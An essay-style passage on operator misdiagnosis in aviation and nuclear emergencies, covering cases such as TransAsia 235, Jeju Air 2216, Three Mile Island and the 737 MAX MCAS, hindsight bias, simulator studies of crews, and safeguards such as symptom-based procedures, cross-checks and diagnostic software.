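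Forty-six seconds later, the captain, who was flying, shut down the left engine, which was working normally (AIN, *Report Says TransAsia Pilot Shut Down Wrong Engine*, 2015). The aircraft stalled, hit a bridge and fell into the Keelung River, and 43 people died.

Eight seconds before the crash the captain, Liao Chien-tsung, said, "Wow, pulled back the wrong side throttle" (South China Morning Post's *Pilot in crashed TransAsia flight shut down plane’s only working engine*). The cockpit recording makes a slip unlikely, although the remark sounds as if he had just noticed one. Liao had announced that he would pull back engine one, the left-hand engine, before he did so. The other pilot asked him to wait and cross-check. Liao later shut the same engine down with a different lever, so a slip would have had to happen twice, on two controls, after he had named the wrong side aloud.

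It was therefore more probably a misdiagnosis, but an unusual one, because Liao correctly recognised that the aircraft had lost the thrust of one engine and was wrong only about which. The instruments were also less ambiguous than those on the Merlin, because a cockpit display identified engine two. The investigators found that the crew had acted without carrying out the procedure for identifying the failure. Liao may never have worked out which engine had failed, and may have picked one under stress and kept to it.

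His employer had reason to doubt how well he would handle an emergency. He had failed a simulator check for promotion to captain the year before, partly because of "insufficient knowledge" of engine flameout. According to Gulf Times, the final report described "continued difficulties" with emergencies in his training. AVweb's *TransAsia ATR-72 Stalled After Engine Failure* reports that investigators found gaps in the airline's training procedures, and AIN reports that they also criticised the regulator's oversight. James Albright, a pilot who writes accident case studies, thinks that simulator performance could have predicted the outcome, and that the other pilot could have been more assertive.

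### Jeju Air Flight 2216

The evidence on a more recent accident is much less settled. On 29 December 2024 a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 hit birds while approaching Muan airport in South Korea. It landed on its belly, slid off the runway and struck a concrete structure holding a localiser, a radio antenna that guides aircraft to the runway. The crash killed 179 of the 181 people on board.

*Пассажирский самолет столкнулся с птицами при посадке*, an article on the Kazakh news site Мой ГОРОД, gives a timeline of a passenger plane's collision with birds during landing. At 8:58:11 the pilots talked about a flock of birds below them, and they soon broke off the landing. Both engines kept running after the collision, but the right one ran unevenly and gave off flames and black smoke. At 8:58:45 the pilots shut down the left engine. Both flight recorders stopped five seconds later, more than four minutes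 before the final impact at 9:02:57.

In July 2025 South Korean investigators planned to announce that the crew had shut down the less damaged engine. They withdrew the announcement after protests from bereaved families, who said the investigators were blaming the pilots without releasing the evidence. The airline's pilots' union said the statement misled the public by implying that nothing was wrong with the left engine, when investigators had found bird remains in both engines. Families and pilots also argued that the concrete structure had turned a survivable landing into a disaster.

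The investigators had announced no formal cause by late August 2026. That month, police sought the indictment of seven transport ministry officials (95.5 WSB, *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials*, 2026). Police suspected them of preparing press statements that wrongly claimed the localiser met the rules (Astro Awani, *Kes tujuh pegawai dirujuk kepada pendakwa raya*, 2026).

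TransAsia 235 and the Merlin are good evidence that the pattern persists, but Jeju Air 2216 should not yet count as a misdiagnosis. Even if the left-hand engine turns out to have been in better condition, investigators learned that by taking both engines apart, whereas the pilots had about half a minute to judge. Whether it was a misdiagnosis also depends on whether the pilots meant to shut down the left-hand engine. Investigators may be able to tell that from the recorders, but not what the crew saw or tried in the last four minutes.

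### What accident files leave out

Some safety researchers object to the whole idea that operators make failures worse, partly on statistical grounds. Suppose, using invented figures, that crews face 10,000 engine malfunctions and misread 100 of them. Four of the misread malfunctions end in an accident, as does one of the 9,900 that crews read correctly.

Crews misread only 1 per cent of malfunctions, and only 4 per cent of those misreadings led to an accident. Someone who reads only the five accident reports will instead find a misreading in four of them, or 80 per cent. That figure measures how often an accident involved a misreading, which people easily confuse with how often a misreading leads to an accident.

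The example also leaves out what would have happened if nobody had intervened. If 500 of the 10,000 aircraft would otherwise have crashed, the crews prevented nearly all of those accidents and caused at most a few. Investigators can rarely estimate this number, because when an intervention succeeds, nobody sees what would have happened without it. So the record supports the claim that operators sometimes make a failure worse, but not that they do so more often than they make it better. In the Australian figures, crews appear to have helped more often than they did harm, at least with turboprop engines.

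### Judging with the outcome known

In 1975 the American psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, a set of experiments on how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement of how predictable it was. In one, participants read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent on average. Fischhoff told another group that the British had won and asked how likely each outcome had been, given the passage. This group gave a British victory about 57 per cent. Groups told of a different outcome gave that one a higher probability instead. In a second experiment he asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not, but they still rated it as more likely than people who really did not know.

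Participants also changed their minds about which facts in the passage mattered. This is a serious problem for accident investigators, who have to decide which of hundreds of readings an operator should have noticed. The rising level and falling pressure at Three Mile Island look like an obvious clue to anyone who knows that the loop was boiling.

Hindsight also affects experts' judgments. In 1991, Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in a series of real cases. They wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

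Some judgements about an accident remain valid despite hindsight. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies in 2004 and found a moderate average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Hindsight also has much less influence on evidence about the physical sequence of events, such as when a pilot moved a lever, than on opinions about what the pilot should have known.

Public opinion of Liao shows how much people's judgment of an operator can depend on what they know. According to the South China Morning Post, people at first hailed him as a hero for steering the aircraft away from buildings. They later learned that he had shut down the working engine.

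### The dispute over "human error"

David Woods and Richard Cook argue that "human error" is a label people attach after the event. In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), Cook, an anaesthetist, wrote that every action a practitioner takes is in effect a gamble, because its outcome is uncertain at the time. People later judge the action by its result, seeing a blunder if it failed and skill if it succeeded.

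Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006) that people do what makes sense to them at the time, given their goals, their knowledge and where their attention is. An investigator who finds an action baffling should therefore keep looking until it makes sense. Stopping at "the pilot erred" leaves in place whatever made the action seem right, and the next pilot may do the same.

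This approach has often been useful, as when Derivan traced the decision at Three Mile Island to the operators' training. But its explanations can become impossible to disprove, since a determined investigator can find some context in which almost any action makes sense. James Reason recommended a more demanding check, the substitution test, which he credited to Neil Johnston, an airline pilot and researcher. Investigators using it consider whether other people with the same training and information would probably have done the same thing.

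Operators facing similar evidence did not always act alike. Crews at two nuclear plants reduced injection for the same reason, which strongly suggests that the problem lay in their training. Before Air France 447, other crews who lost their airspeed readings kept roughly to their intended paths, so the pilot flying was less typical, although his aircraft had also confused him more. On TransAsia 235, the other pilot had the same display as Liao and asked for a cross-check. It is hard to argue that the evidence made Liao's choice reasonable, though there is a good case that his airline should not have put him in that position.

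In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examines who takes the blame when an automated system fails. She compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the driver. She argues that the nearest human absorbs the moral and legal responsibility, even if they had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Three Mile Island and Air France 447 are two of her main examples.

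Blame often starts with the operator but sometimes shifts to companies or officials. The Paris Court of Appeal held Airbus and Air France entirely responsible for the loss of Flight 447, seven years after Elish's paper, and in the Jeju Air case police have pursued ministry officials. These outcomes followed years of pressure from families who had lawyers and public attention. Elish's argument seems to explain early blame better than it predicts who will eventually be held responsible.

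### Qantas Flight 32

Successful interventions get less attention, but investigators have documented some well. On 4 November 2010 an Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. About four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the failure to an oil pipe that the manufacturer had not made to specification. Fragments of the disc tore through the wing, cutting wiring and puncturing fuel tanks.

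The central display showed dozens of messages about the engines, hydraulics, fuel, brakes and flight controls. No crew had trained for this combination. Five pilots were in the cockpit instead of the usual three, because one captain was assessing the flight and another was supervising him.

The aircraft was still controllable, so the crew stayed near the airport and spent about 50 minutes working through the procedures on the display. Some messages called for moving fuel between tanks, but the pilots did not know whether the pipes were intact, so they left the fuel where it was. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later wrote that he stopped trying to keep track of everything that had failed and concentrated on what still worked.

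Before landing, the crew tested how the aircraft handled at low speed. They calculated that it could stop with about 100 metres of runway to spare, and it stopped with about 150. The crew then could not shut down one engine for more than two hours, and fuel was leaking near the hot brakes. De Crespigny kept the passengers on board until they could leave by stairs, and nobody was hurt.

The crew only needed to know which systems they could rely on, and didn't have to identify the burst disc. They could test the systems gradually, with steps they could reverse. They also had more people to share the work, and they had time, as the Merlin crew probably did. The crew of TransAsia 235 had less than two minutes between the failure and the crash.

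Hindsight affects judgements of this case too. Evacuation slides can injure people, and fuel and foam on the ground added to the risk, so there were good reasons to keep the passengers on board. But if the leaking fuel had caught fire, many people would have called the same decision reckless.

A French crew faced a smaller surprise in 2017, when the outer right-hand engine of an Air France A380 with 521 people on board broke up in flight. According to Aviation Week's *Crew Successfully Handled Altitude, Passengers After Engine Breakup*, the flight computer calculated a lower altitude at which the aircraft should have been able to hold its speed. The calculation assumed that the failed engine was turning freely in the airflow and did not allow for the extra drag of a badly damaged one. According to BEA investigators, the crew were surprised that they could not hold that altitude, but they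 gave up their first plan, descended further and landed safely in Canada.

### Explaining an action and preventing it

As the critics rightly say, a reasonable person may take a harmful action, but the action is still harmful. The Kegworth crew had good reason to believe they had found the faulty engine, but they shut down the working engine and lost the power they needed. Neither "misdiagnosis" nor "error of commission" implies that the operator was careless or deserves punishment.

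Dekker and Woods would probably accept this much, since they want to change the conditions that make harmful actions look sensible. To do that, designers need to know which actions caused harm. An airline that recorded only that "the system failed" on TransAsia 235 would have no particular reason to examine how its pilots identify a failed engine.

Experiments also show that hindsight did not create the pattern. In Rudolph's study of 39 anaesthesia trainees, researchers chose the fault, a blocked tube, beforehand and recorded every response, successful or not. Eleven trainees fixated on a wrong diagnosis. The Black Hawk pilots who lost both engines did so under similar experimental conditions.

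The objections do affect which safeguards make sense. If operators rescue many more systems than they harm, a rule that stops them from intervening could kill more people than it saves. A lock that prevents a crew from shutting down two engines would have helped the Merlin crew, but it could kill a crew with two engines on fire. Sallee and Gibbons suggested a milder measure, an automatic warning that prompts the pilot to recheck the choice of engine before shutting it down. It would leave the decision with the pilot, but it would help only if the automation had identified the fault correctly.

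## What nuclear plants and airlines changed, and how well it works

A warning that makes a pilot recheck the choice of engine is only as reliable as the diagnosis behind it. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry looked for safeguards that would work even when nobody had the right diagnosis. It rewrote emergency procedures, added instruments, put an extra engineer on each shift and, in some countries, designed plants to stay safe for the first half-hour of an emergency without human action. Airlines rely more on drills, cross-checks and simulator training. Researchers have tested several of these measures with working crews, sometimes in invented emergencies that the safeguard did not fit.

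### Procedures that do not need a diagnosis

Before 1979, emergency procedures were mostly event-based. Operators decided what kind of accident they had, then opened the procedure for it, so a misdiagnosis led them to the wrong procedure. A symptom-based procedure is based on measured conditions, which operators can read without knowing the cause. They may still misdiagnose the accident, but they are less likely to act on the mistake.

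The version that Westinghouse and its customers developed combines both approaches. After a shutdown, every crew starts with the same procedure, and the readings at certain steps determine which procedure they use next, such as the one for a leak. Meanwhile, a crew member keeps checking six critical safety functions, which must be maintained no matter what has broken. The chain reaction must stay stopped, the core must be cooled, the plant must have a way to get rid of the heat, the reactor vessel and the containment building must stay intact, and the primary loop must hold the right amount of water. A colour shows the status of each function, and if one turns red, the crew leave their current procedure and restore that function first.

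The rule for stopping emergency injection shows how this differs from the practice at Three Mile Island. There, the operators cut injection back because of one reading, the pressurizer level. Under the Westinghouse procedures, a crew may stop it only if four conditions hold together:

1. The primary water is well below its boiling point.
2. The steam generators have enough water or feedwater to remove heat.
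3. Primary pressure is stable or rising.
4. The pressurizer level is above a minimum, which can be as low as 4 per cent.

Operators check the first condition with a subtraction:

margin to boiling = boiling point at the measured pressure − measured water temperature

In normal operation at Three Mile Island, the water in the loop was at 600°F, about 50°F below its boiling point of about 650°F at 2,200 psi. That margin shrank to zero as the pressure fell. When the operators cut back injection, the high water level met the fourth condition, but the pressure was falling and the steam generators had no feedwater. A crew following the four conditions would have left the injection pumps running, even without knowing that a valve was stuck.

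Within weeks of the accident, the NRC told similar plants to keep injecting until the water was at least 50°F below boiling, which was a simpler form of this rule. The later procedures also address the opposite mistake by having the crew restart the pumps if the margin disappears after injection has stopped or if they cannot keep the level above its minimum.

### Thirty-eight simulated emergencies

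In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) tested whether operators only have to read and obey such procedures, using scenarios that the procedures did not fully cover. They ran two kinds of accident, each in two versions, on the training simulators of two American plants. Up to 11 crews took part in each version, and the researchers analysed 38 runs.

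One accident closely resembled the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The plant lost all its feedwater, and a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer leaked. To get water back into the steam generators, crews had to lower the pressure in them, which also cooled and shrank the primary water. This masked the leak at first, because cooling and a leak both lower the primary pressure and the pressurizer level. Then the level began to rise while the primary pressure kept falling, as happened at Three Mile Island. The procedures didn't help crews find the leak.

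In the first version, five of the eight crews whose runs counted worked out that steam was escaping from the pressurizer. Four of them closed the block valve. The supervisor of the fifth refused because he feared he might not be able to reopen it when he needed it. One crew identified the leak within five minutes of seeing the level climb, and closed the valve before the tank that collects the steam could burst. Another crew saw the same signs, watched the tank burst, and wondered about a failed seal, but never connected the readings.

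This was far better than the 140 minutes it took to close the block valve at Three Mile Island, but these crews expected trouble, and that accident had shaped their training. Even so, three of the eight missed the leak. Roth and colleagues judged that their mistake would not have destroyed the core, because the procedures would eventually have led them to act, though only after conditions had become much worse.

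In the second version, crews got the feedwater back and returned to the ordinary shutdown procedure, which was now wrong for the plant's condition. One step was to close valves they had just opened to restore the feedwater. All eight crews that reached this step sensibly left the valves open. Another step was to start injection if the pressure was below 1,830 psi. All seven crews that reached that step did not start it, because they believed their own cooling had lowered the pressure. Five were right, but in the other two runs the relief valve was still leaking and injection was needed.

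So a crew that followed this step exactly would have been wrong in five cases, while crews that used their judgement were wrong in two. The two kinds of error were not equally serious, though, because unnecessary injection risked losing the feedwater again, while failing to inject let the primary loop keep losing water. One of the two crews did start injection later, when the margin to boiling fell below its limit, which was the second criterion for injecting.

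In every scenario, at least one crew failed to identify the problem. Roth and colleagues put the share at roughly 10 per cent, but in the first feedwater scenario three of eight crews missed the leak. The results show that people still have to diagnose faults when they use symptom-based procedures, and that some crews will get hard cases wrong. They do not show how often crews fail in real emergencies, because the researchers had chosen difficult events, the two companies had volunteered, and a few crews included someone who knew the scenario beforehand.

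### What the new instruments show

After 1979 the NRC required plants to show operators reliably whether relief valves were open, by sensing either the valve itself or the flow in the pipe downstream. It also required better ways of detecting a poorly cooled core. Many plants added meters showing how close the cooling water was to boiling and gauges for the water level in the reactor vessel. These instruments address the signals that reach the operator, which are the first link in the chain.

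The vessel gauge proved useful in the feedwater scenario. At least six of the eight crews checked it though no procedure or alarm prompted them to, and seven concluded that a steam bubble had formed in the reactor. The operators in 1979 had no such gauge and did not realize that one had formed in theirs.

NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes a stronger test of the valve indication, using fourteen crews of licensed operators on a simulator at Halden in Norway. In one scenario, the crews used a relief valve to lower the pressure, and the valve then failed to close properly. Seven crews had an indicator that showed the valve as closed, and none of them dealt with the leak within the five minutes allowed. The other seven had an indicator that showed it was still open, and all of them closed the block valve in time. Few safeguards have such clear evidence, although five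 minutes was a strict limit and clearer signs of the leak would have appeared later.

A worn valve can leak even when fully shut, so a correct "closed" reading can still mislead operators who take it to mean "not leaking". To detect a leak, they need to check the temperature or flow downstream of the valve, or the pressure in the tank it empties into.

The NRC also required a safety parameter display, a screen that shows the readings for the critical safety functions in one place. At Three Mile Island, many useful readings had been on panels out of sight. When the NRC surveyed American plants in 1989, it found that many of the displays did not yet meet its requirements.

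### When the symptom itself is false

A symptom-based procedure depends on accurate measurements, and the Halden researchers tested this weakness in another scenario. If a plant loses all its feedwater, the crew's last resort is "bleed and feed", in which they open the pressurizer's relief valves and inject cold water so that the escaping water and steam carry the heat away. The procedure required this once the level gauges on two of the three steam generators read below 12 per cent. In the harder version of the scenario, two gauges stuck above 12 per cent, so the criterion would never be met.

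| Task at Halden | Crews in time, easier version | Crews in time, harder version | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate a steam generator with a burst tube | 13 of 14 | 7 of 14 | A broken steam pipe and no radiation readings |
| Start bleed and feed before the steam generators were empty | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Two of the three level gauges stuck too high |

Even the three successes in the bottom row were partly luck. Two of the crews had accidentally raised the primary pressure, which met a different criterion for bleed and feed. In the third, an operator noticed that the levels made no sense and persuaded the supervisor to act. That crew also had more time than the rest because it had been slow to lower the pressure in the steam generators.

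The seven late crews had different difficulties. Three relied on single readings and never called up the trends, which would have shown that two steam generators had stopped emptying for no clear reason. Two had the trends on screen but were too busy trying to restore feedwater to think about them. In the other two, someone suspected the gauges, but the crew kept trying to restore feedwater anyway. A better display would probably have helped the first three crews more than the others.

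The crews were one operator short, and they trained for this emergency only once every six years, normally with working gauges. A full crew with recent practice might have done better. Still, the criterion was supposed to let them act without diagnosing the failure, and they instead had to work out that the instruments were wrong, which was harder.

Thirteen teams of analysts had tried to predict how likely the crews were to fail, using established methods of human reliability analysis. Their estimates for the same task varied widely, and some were far too optimistic about the hardest tasks. Analysts often assumed that detailed procedures would keep crews on one path, but the crews took many. No method was reliably cautious, so a regulator cannot treat any one method's estimate as a safe upper limit on the chance of failure. A follow-up, *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and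 colleagues, 2016), made a similar comparison on an American plant's simulator. It was designed to have several teams use each method, which helps separate a method's faults from those of the people applying it.

### Grace periods

All seven late crews started bleed and feed between 4 and 24 minutes after the steam generators had emptied, within the 25 minutes that the experiment allowed for preventing core damage. NRC attributes their recovery partly to what had changed by then. The false gauges showed flat lines at different levels, which looked obviously wrong, and the pump that the crews had been trying to use had stopped, so it no longer distracted them.

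A grace period is time after an accident begins when the plant can keep itself safe without operators acting. Under German nuclear safety standards, automatic systems must be able to control the accidents the plant is designed for without any manual action in the first 30 minutes. Designers have to show by calculation that the plant stays within its limits for that long. Some newer reactors have much longer grace periods. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 to stay cool for 72 hours without operators or outside power, using gravity, stored water and natural circulation.

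Operators can lose a grace period by intervening. At Three Mile Island, the automatic pumps gave operators time to think, but they lost it by cutting the pumps back. In 1991, operators at Crystal River bypassed emergency injection, against procedure and company policy. The time is guaranteed only if people leave the automatic systems alone or cannot easily override them. In German plants, commands from the reactor protection system take priority over manual ones, which makes it harder for operators to take a wrong action early on.

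Designers can also promise operators time only for accidents they have analysed. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami knocked out most of the electrical power that cooling and instruments depended on, and operators had to improvise long before they understood the state of the reactors.

### A reviewer who is not at the controls

People who did not help form the first explanation may find it easier to drop. In one of Roth's scenarios, water from the primary loop leaked into a low-pressure cooling system and burst a pipe. Five of the 11 crews started with an implausible explanation, and three of them later corrected it. Each time, the better explanation came from someone other than the person who had suggested the first. Three cases are not many, but they fit what happened at Three Mile Island, where a supervisor arriving for the next shift had operators close the block valve.

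The NRC tried to make this kind of help routine. From 1980, it required American plants to have a shift technical advisor, an engineer who would assess the plant as a whole and not operate the controls. The role is meant to counter fixation, the third link in the chain.

In one of Roth's recordings, an advisor helped a crew that kept moving back and forth between two procedures. With the injection pumps on, the pressure rose slightly, so the crew moved to the procedure for stopping injection. When they stopped the pumps, the pressure fell, which sent them back to the leak procedure, where they turned the pumps on again. The advisor saw that they would never reach the steps for cooling the plant. He suggested leaving the pumps off this time, so that the pressure would still be falling at the step where they kept turning back. This ended the loop, although a specialist the researchers consulted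 thought the crew should have kept the pumps on and not moved to the procedure for stopping injection.

An advisor can also be wrong. In the feedwater scenario, one crew was considering injection when the advisor recommended waiting. An advisor also has to be present to help. On 9 June 1985, Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the relief valve had stuck in 1977, lost all its feedwater. According to the NRC's investigation, both channels of the safety parameter display were already out of order, and the technical advisor, who was on a 24-hour shift, reached the control room when the event was nearly over. The supervisor put off the drastic cooling measure that the procedure called for, hoping to recover the feedwater. The crew recovered it, and the core was not damaged.

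Later that year the NRC allowed plants to combine the advisor's job with that of a senior operator. This gave the engineer more knowledge of the plant and more authority, but made it harder to stand back. An outsider with authority may help more than one who can only advise. At Crystal River, the whole crew had accepted a snap judgement, and experienced managers in the control room corrected them. The NRC lists those managers as the main factor that helped.

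Dave Strobhar, a human-factors engineer who also worked at Three Mile Island, recommends a "two-strike rule" that a crew can apply without an outsider. Under the rule, described in Chemical Processing's *Fixing Fixation Problems in the Chemical Industry* (2024), operators stop and reassess once two pieces of evidence contradict their explanation. Strobhar had fixated on a wrong explanation himself in a training exercise. Convinced that a pump was drawing in vapour, he blamed a normal level reading on a bad sensor and ignored some pressure spikes. Water in the feed would have explained everything. The rule is a practitioner's advice, not a tested method, and a fixated operator may not count a reading as a strike. But it makes people consider contrary readings together, which they tend not to do when the readings arrive one by one.

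### Holding pitch and thrust

Pilots seldom have half an hour to diagnose a failure or a spare engineer to help, so they memorize a few emergency actions, called memory items. These are most useful when the same action is safe whatever the cause.

The drill for unreliable airspeed is probably the best example. An aircraft of a given weight, with its flaps in a given position, settles at a predictable speed for each combination of nose angle and engine thrust. A pilot who sets both can therefore fly safely without a speed reading. On many Airbus types, if the aircraft is in danger, the crew disconnect the autopilot, flight director and autothrust. They then set the nose 15 degrees up with full thrust just after take-off, 10 degrees with climb thrust up to 10,000 feet, or 5 degrees with climb thrust above that. Once safe, they level off and look up more exact settings in a table. In Boeing's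 drill for the 737, the crew hold 4 degrees and 75 per cent engine speed when the flaps are up.

The pilots don't have to decide which sensor has failed, or even whether the aircraft is too fast or too slow, but they have to recognise that the speed is unreliable and remember the drill. The Air France 447 crew recognised the unreliable speed but didn't remember the drill. The settings are also a compromise, because five degrees is steeper than the normal attitude in cruise. At high altitude the aircraft will start to climb and lose speed, and a pilot who held that setting for too long would create a new problem. Earlier crews who lost their speed readings had mostly kept the aircraft steady without using the drill, so their safe flights are weak evidence that it works.

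### Confirming the engine

Before shutting down an engine, most airline crews follow a short script. One pilot puts a hand on a thrust lever and names the engine. The other checks and says "confirmed", and only then does the first pilot pull the lever back. They repeat the exchange for the fuel switch. Pulling the lever back is reversible, so the crew can pause to see whether the trouble stops before they cut off the fuel. Many airlines also forbid the drill below 400 feet after take-off, which gives the crew a few seconds to fly the aircraft and look carefully at the problem.

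The value of the second pilot's check depends on how independent it is. Swain and Guttmann's handbook includes formulas for this, in which N is the chance that the checker, working alone, would make the same mistake. The last column assumes that N is 1 per cent.

| Dependence between the two people | Chance that the checker misses the error | If N is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | N | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 6% |
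| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 15% |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | about 50% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

Suppose a pilot picks the wrong engine in one malfunction out of 100. With an independent check, the crew would shut down the wrong engine once in 10,000 malfunctions, but if the check were highly dependent on the first pilot's judgement, they would do so about once in 200. The formulas are based on judgement, and they did poorly in a related use at Halden. Most analysts applied them to crews that had missed the deadline for bleed and feed, and underestimated recovery because the formulas did not account for new evidence. They are still a useful reminder that approval by a second person may not be an independent check.

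At Kegworth, the commander apparently trusted the first officer's answer, which came close to complete dependence. In Sallee and Gibbons's study, all 27 large-jet crews that shut down or throttled back a healthy engine had at least two pilots. On TransAsia 235, the second pilot asked for a cross-check, but the captain carried on. A script that has each pilot read the instruments before either names an engine would make the check more independent, though it would take a few seconds longer.

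### Practising the unexpected

Sometimes training has to change before more of it can help. For years, pilots practised recovering from an approaching stall while losing as little height as possible, by adding power and holding the nose nearly level. In a full stall, this can keep the wing stalled. The Federal Aviation Administration changed its guidance in 2012, and pilots now lower the nose first and accept losing height. Since 2019 it has also required American airline pilots to practise full stalls in a simulator. European airlines have had to teach upset prevention and recovery since 2016.

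Early evidence suggested that pilots learn to handle the upsets they practise and few others. In 2002 Valerie Gawron, a human-factors researcher, used a Learjet that could imitate an airliner in trouble to test 40 airline pilots with different amounts of upset training. All 40 recovered from windshear, a sudden change of wind that airline pilots regularly practise handling. Few knew how to bank the aircraft to lower a nose that was too high, and the pilots' recoveries from stalls caused by ice were inadequate.

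In Landman's 2018 experiment, varied and unpredictable practice helped pilots handle a new emergency. Instructors can change the altitude, the order of events and the first symptom, so that pilots have to recognise the problem as well as respond to it. This training addresses pilots' first explanation of a failure as well as their surprise. But the groups were small and the test came soon after the training, so the study provides little evidence of how pilots would cope a year later.

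Researchers have also tried training pilots to handle the surprise itself. In 2020 Landman and her colleagues tested a routine called COOL, in which pilots calm down, observe, outline the problem and lead. Pilots who had learned it made better decisions in surprising scenarios than a comparison group, but some worked through it when they should have been attending to the aircraft. Pausing to think is a good safeguard in cruise but not in the first seconds of a stall, so pilots need to have the aircraft under control before they start the routine.

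Nobody has yet shown that upset or surprise training reduces fatal accidents. Such accidents are so rare that it would take many years to see an effect, and airlines have made many other changes in the meantime.

### Computers that help with the diagnosis

Some engineers hope that computers can make the diagnoses that people find hard. In the project that led to Roth's study, researchers had already built an artificial intelligence program that imitated an operator's reasoning. When they tried it on two simulated leaks into the low-pressure cooling system, it detected disturbances sooner than human crews and followed their implications more thoroughly. The researchers then tried to extend it to use emergency procedures too, but never got it through a complete run.

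A computer that diagnoses faults well on its own may still be of little help to the person using it. In 1987 Roth and two colleagues watched technicians troubleshoot equipment with an expert system that prompted them for readings and displayed instructions. The faults often didn't follow the path the system's designers had foreseen. Technicians who thought about the fault for themselves coped better than those who only entered answers to the prompts.

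Current projects add language models, which could at least make the computer's reasoning easier to question. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim of Argonne National Laboratory described one such system in 2024. A physics-based program identifies the fault from sensor data, and a language model explains the result and answers the operator's questions. They demonstrated it on a molten-salt test facility, where conditions are very different from those a control room crew faces in an emergency. Plants have started with easier tasks. The owner of Diablo Canyon in California began introducing a generative AI tool in late 2024 to search the plant's documents, not to diagnose faults or run the reactor. As of 2026, there still seem to be few published trials of licensed crews using such aids during unfamiliar failures.

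In digital control rooms, software can check each condition in a procedure and display the result, which saves work and prevents some slips. But software that simply repeated the false gauge readings at Halden would have shown that bleed and feed was not yet needed. Software that checked the readings against each other, by comparing the trends of all three steam generators, might have caught the fault.

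Strobhar hopes that automating routine steps will free operators to watch the whole plant. That may work if they use the time to track what the automation is doing. Bainbridge would presumably answer that operators who no longer carry out the steps will gradually understand them less well.

### The cost of waiting for permission

Rules that keep operators from acting too soon can also delay necessary action. In the feedwater scenario with the leaking valve, a note in the procedure allowed crews to start injection by hand if conditions "degrade". Six of the eight crews said afterwards that they thought they had to wait for a specific limit, such as a vessel level of 40 per cent. Four of the crews that discussed injection decided against it because they could not find a step that required it. By then the pressurizer was full or nearly full in most runs, and the water level in the reactor vessel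 was falling.

Crews had a reason to wait, because injection would have helped the primary loop but might have delayed the return of the feedwater. Roth and colleagues were worried that few crews weighed that benefit against the possible delay. Crews had come to assume that they were not allowed to take an action unless the procedures told them to. At the second plant, some crews took the same note to apply as soon as the pressurizer level fell below 17 per cent, so clearer wording might help. But procedure writers cannot foresee every combination of faults, and each extra branch gives crews more to search through.

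Pilots face the same problem. When geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 over New York in January 2009, the crew turned to a checklist written for losing both engines at cruising altitude. They were below 3,000 feet and had time for only about a third of it. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, well before that step in the checklist. Investigators credited this with keeping the aircraft's electrical power and flight protections working. The aircraft landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people survived.

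His departure from the checklist order was easy to defend, because starting a generator could do little harm if he was wrong. Switching off an engine or an emergency pump could do more harm, so the calculation about acting or checking first supports treating the two differently. A sensible rule can let operators add cooling, power or height on their own judgement but require a check before they remove any. This rule fails in some cases, such as when an engine is on fire and has to be shut down at once.

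In the scenarios in Roth's study with a leak into the low-pressure system, crews had to find the leak and also cool the plant quickly. Six crews divided the work, with some members following the procedure while others looked for the leak. They reached the cooling procedure after 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 minutes for ten crews that alternated between the two jobs. The researchers did not assign crews to either style, so better crews may simply have been more inclined to divide the work. Dividing the work also requires close communication. In one crew, the people looking for the leak shut off a cooling circuit that their colleagues later needed for the procedure. The supervisor, who had been following both efforts, realised what had happened and proposed restoring the half of the circuit that was not leaking.

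## When the machine misreads the fault

Operators misread faults partly because they are surprised, short of time and attached to their first idea. Software has no startle reflex and can act in a fraction of a second, so one proposal is to let it intervene and keep people away from the controls. This would have worked at Three Mile Island, where the emergency cooling started automatically and would have protected the core if operators had not cut it back.

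But software also acts on a model of the situation, which may be as simple as a threshold for one reading, and that model can be wrong. Wrong models contributed to the loss of two Boeing airliners and to a serious injury in San Francisco.

### One bad sensor on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up when the angle of attack is high. To offset this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which brought the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor measured an angle of attack above a threshold. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate it.

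*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board based on preliminary findings, describes three flights on which a sensor gave a false high reading. Pilots could stop MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

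The first flight was a Lion Air service to Jakarta on 28 October 2018. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column shook, which is a stall warning, and the displays on the two sides showed different speeds and altitudes. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. After this had happened several times, the crew noticed that the trim was moving by itself. The captain turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and turned it off again. He had found a quick, reversible way to test his explanation, something the Kegworth pilots never did. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit may also have helped.

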